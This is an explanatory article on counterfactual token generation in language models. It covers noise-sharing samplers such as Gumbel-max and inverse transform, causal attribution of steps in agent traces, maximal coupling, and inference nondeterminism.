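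*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. An experimenter changes "blue" to "purple" and has the model continue from there. With new random draws, the model might thank the user for asking. If it reuses the original draws, it might instead say that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the original reply.

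### The sampler as a function of noise

To keep the draws, the experimenter has to write sampling as a fixed function of the token probabilities and random noise. There is more than one way to do this.

Inverse transform sampling lists the tokens in some order and gives each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. It then draws one random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate noise value for every token from a bell-like, lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks:

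the token t with the largest value of log p(t) + noise(t)

Both methods pick each token with the right probability, so they give the same averages, but they can give different answers about what would have happened in a particular run.

In the invented maths example, a plan raises the success rate from 51.2% to 66.4%. Suppose we pair each run that has a plan with a run that doesn't, and count how often only one of the two is correct:

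| Random numbers | Correct only with the plan | Correct only without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for each run | 32.4% | 17.2% | 15.2 points |
| Shared, options in a fixed order | 15.2% | 0% | 15.2 points |
| Shared, most probable option first | 43.6% | 28.4% | 15.2 points |

In the second row, the plan turns some messy expressions clean and never turns a clean one messy. Gumbel-max gives the same result here because each choice has only two options. In the third row, the order of the options changes along with the probabilities, so the clean expression comes first with the plan and the messy one comes first without it. A draw of 0.3 then gives a clean expression with the plan and a messy one without it, while a draw of 0.9 does the reverse. In more than a quarter of all runs, the plan now turns a clean expression messy, although the model's probabilities are the same.

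No measurement of averages can tell these rows apart. For a patient, we could learn nothing more, because nobody can inspect the mechanism behind the patient's luck. But a language model's sampler is software, so we can inspect how it makes random choices. According to *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), when a request has a fixed seed, the sampler draws one random number for each candidate token, divides the token's probability by that number, and picks the token with the largest result, which is equivalent to Gumbel-max.

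The software therefore determines what would have happened, but this is slightly unsatisfying because the result depends partly on the sampler. Reordering the vocabulary in an inverse transform sampler would change that result for many runs without changing the model's output probabilities.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, argue for choosing a function with counterfactual stability, which means that the original choice should change only to an option whose probability has risen relative to that of the original choice. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the second one occurs. An intervention changes the probabilities to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Inverse transform sampling in the listed order switches to the third outcome, even though that outcome has become less likely and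 the second hasn't. Swapping the last two outcomes in the list makes it switch to the fourth instead. Gumbel-max keeps the second outcome in 77% of such runs and switches to the fourth in the rest.

### Cheaper averages from shared noise

Sharing noise between two arms of an experiment, an old technique called common random numbers, can also reduce the error in an average. In the maths example, measuring the plan's effect to a given precision takes about 73% fewer pairs of runs with a fixed-order sampler than with new draws, but 47% more with the most-probable-first sampler. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports reductions of up to 75% when comparing whole models on benchmarks.

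The noise should be shared between the two arms but not between different questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* found that when Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of multiple-choice questions with one seed for all of them, each set of random numbers pushed many answers towards the same letters. The mix of letters varied 11.8 times as much between passes as it did after shuffling, compared with 1.03 times for independent draws. A researcher who treated those answers as independent would be far too confident in the result.

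### Replaying real text

Chatzi and colleagues saved the state of the random number generator at every token so they could recreate the noise later. Reusing the seed alone doesn't work, because the edited text becomes part of the input and the generator starts from its first number after that text, instead of continuing from the state it had reached at that point in the original run.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. The researchers then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random draws, the story changed within a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence was identical and the story diverged in the one after it, but the ending still changed, with Maeve reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 edits to replies from two models, text written with the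 original draws stayed closer to the original than text written with new ones.

Most existing traces have no saved noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, showed how to infer possible noise values from the text if the model's weights are available. At each position, the token that appears must have had the highest total of log probability and noise. Their method draws noise values at random from those that meet this condition and reuses them in the altered run. Many sets of values fit, so the result for a recorded run is a probability, such as a 70% chance that the altered run would have ended correctly.

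Reusing the noise attached to tokens can also preserve the wrong feature of a choice. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. Replaying the noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although its first choice was the cautious one. Their method instead classifies each action by its meaning, such as cautious or brave, and preserves that meaning.

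Changes in length cause a similar problem in reasoning text. If a replacement sentence is one token longer than the original, the noise that helped choose a number may instead help choose the word before it. Restarting the token count at each new sentence would help as long as the two versions have matching sentences.

### An inert step that looks decisive

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) tests fresh and shared noise on an invented agent with four steps. Each step takes the value 0 or 1:

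- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1, a retrieval, is a coin flip that affects both the tool call and the outcome.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise.

The outcome is 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call. In the run under study, both are 1, so the outcome is 1. Mahale redraws one step, lets the later steps change as a result, and subtracts the original outcome from the new average. For the direct effect, Mahale holds the later steps at their original values. The mediated effect is the shared-noise effect minus the direct effect.

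| Step | Fresh noise | Shared noise | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh noise, redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval, so the average outcome falls to 0.5 whether the experimenter redraws step 0 or only the retrieval. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal in every run of this chain, so more samples would never reveal a difference between them. With shared noise, the retrieval stays the same unless the experimenter redraws it, and the inert steps score exactly zero.

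The problem comes partly from the fresh noise and partly from comparing the new runs with one finished run. The before-and-after comparison in *Thought Anchors* needs no shared noise, and on this chain it would give the four steps effects of 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05. (These are positive because they measure what the original step added.) A researcher who wants average effects therefore doesn't need to replay anything. But the retrieval would get 0.45 whether the tool call then copied or reversed it, and only shared noise takes account of what happened in this run.

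### What a zero means

Suppose the tool call reverses the retrieval, as it does in about one run in ten. The retrieval is 1, the tool call is 0 and the outcome is 0.5. If the experimenter changes the retrieval to 0 and keeps the noise the same, the tool call reverses that too and becomes 1, so the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is therefore zero, as it is for the inert steps. But its direct effect is −0.25, because redrawing the retrieval while holding the tool call at 0 lowers the average outcome to 0.25.

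That zero correctly shows that a different retrieval would not have changed the outcome of this run. The retrieval still had two effects, which cancelled out. In Mahale's chain, they cancel exactly only when the two paths have equal weight.

Effects of zero should be far more common when the outcome is either right or wrong. In the maths example with a fixed-order sampler, removing the plan leaves the result unchanged in 85% of runs, even though planning helps on average. If a single run would have ended the same way without a step, that is weak evidence about what the step generally does.

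Resampling also gives a score of zero to any step the model takes with certainty, because the redrawn step always matches the original. For example, a tool call that always copied the retrieval would score zero, however much the outcome depended on the call. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting how often the redrawn step differs from the original.

### Where the outcome was settled, and what made the difference

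Under Shah's rule, the step to blame is the latest one with a clear effect, which is the last point where choosing again could still change the outcome. In all 60 runs of the four-step chain to which Mahale applied the rule, that step was the tool call. The retrieval had the largest shared-noise effect in 52 of those runs. In the other eight, the tool call must have reversed the retrieval, because the retrieval scores zero only in that case.

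Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became settled and the shared-noise effect finds which step made the difference. Someone who wants to add a final approval before an agent acts needs to know where the outcome became settled. Repairing the agent probably requires knowing which step made the difference, since fixing the tool call would do little about a bad retrieval.

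The figure of 52 out of 60 also makes the disagreement look broader than it is. The disagreement depends on the tool call's 10% chance of reversing the retrieval, which gives the last step a small effect of its own. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, the retrieval would be to blame under Shah's rule too.

### A mediated share of four-thirds

The fraction of a step's effect that passes through later steps is a flawed summary of the step because it can exceed one. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this fraction before finding such a case.

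The case uses the same chain with a different outcome, 0.2 × retrieval − 0.8 × tool call. In the original run both are 1, so the outcome is −0.6. The effects of redrawing the retrieval are:

- Total effect with shared noise: the tool call follows the retrieval, so the outcome is 0 or −0.6 with equal probability. The average is −0.3, an effect of +0.30.
- Direct effect: the tool call stays at 1, so the outcome is −0.8 or −0.6. The average is −0.7, an effect of −0.10.
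- Mediated effect: 0.30 − (−0.10) = +0.40.

The mediated share is 0.40/0.30, or 4/3. A step that works entirely through later steps has a share of 1, so ranking by share would put this retrieval above it, even though the retrieval's two effects oppose each other. Mahale suggests that something similar could easily happen in an agent with a checking stage, where a retrieved document supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag.

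Statisticians have known about this problem for about 30 years. Mahale's remedy is to report both effects with their signs, leave the share undefined when the signs differ, and state how many steps this excludes. The direct effect also calls for caution, because the experimenter measures it by changing the retrieval while keeping the tool call at 1, a combination the agent would have produced only one time in ten.

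### Keeping two runs together

Sharing noise helps only if the altered run often picks the same tokens as the original. The limit on how often it can do so depends on the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, p and q:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes maximal coupling, the standard procedure that reaches this limit. If the original token is a, the altered run keeps it with probability q(a)/p(a), or always if that ratio is above 1. If it doesn't keep a, it draws from the tokens whose probability has risen, in proportion to the rise. The two runs then agree with probability 1 − TV, the highest possible.

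Reusing one random number with inverse transform sampling usually produces less agreement than maximal coupling. Suppose the original probabilities of three tokens are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the new ones are 1/3 each. The distance is 1/3, so under maximal coupling the two sampled tokens match two-thirds of the time. With inverse transform sampling, shrinking the first token's stretch also moves the second token's stretch, from between 1/2 and 1 to between 1/3 and 2/3. The second token's old and new stretches overlap by only 1/6. Adding the first token's overlap of 1/3 gives a match half the time.

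A realistic vocabulary has many more boundaries to move. In Mahale's simulations with 32 tokens and a distance of 0.18, the two draws matched 82% of the time with maximal coupling and 41% with inverse transform sampling. With 100,000 tokens, the match rate for inverse transform sampling fell as low as 0.4%. These simulations used artificial probabilities, and Mahale warns that only the figure for maximal coupling would carry over to a real model.

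Mahale concludes that replay needs maximal coupling, which requires both the original and the new probabilities. But Mahale assumes that models sample by inverse transform and doesn't test Gumbel-max, which requires only the shared noise. Daliri and colleagues prove that with Gumbel-max the two runs choose the same token at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV) of the time, for any vocabulary size. At a TV of 0.18 that is at least 69%, and in the three-token example Gumbel-max matches maximal coupling exactly. Gumbel-max also fits the question better when the software samples that way, because the altered run then uses the same noise as the original.

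Neither method can keep the two runs identical over a long text. If the distance is only 0.01 at every token, maximal coupling has a 37% chance of keeping them identical for 100 tokens. After the first difference, the two runs have different prefixes, and the distance usually grows.

### When the same run won't repeat

All of this assumes that rerunning a model with the same text and noise gives the same result, which is often false. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

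The output varies because the number of requests that the server processes together, called the batch size, varies with how many other people are using it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model outputs.

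He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new kernels raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. A researcher with their own machine may not need these kernels, since Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time reproduced its output exactly with a fixed seed. Even then, a different chip or software version can change the result.

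These rounding differences should matter little for average effects, because they are unrelated to the step under study and add only a little noise. But they matter a great deal for a claim about one run, because a single different token can change the rest of the text. Mahale guards against this by replaying the run with nothing changed, measuring how much the outcome moves, and reporting no effect smaller than that.

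Mahale also wants companies to record how each random draw was made, with a key that depends only on the run and the step, so that an extra call in the altered run can't shift all the later draws. The proposal is meant for decisions such as credit scoring. People in the EU have had a right to an explanation of such decisions since August 2026, but the logging rules for the systems involved don't apply until December 2027. Mahale says the keys cost nothing to include in a new system and are impossible to add afterwards. The second claim is too pessimistic for a model with available weights, because Ravfogel and colleagues' method can recover a range of noise values that fit the text. It can't recover the actual values, so an applicant who asks whether one step caused their rejection would get a probability instead of a yes or no.
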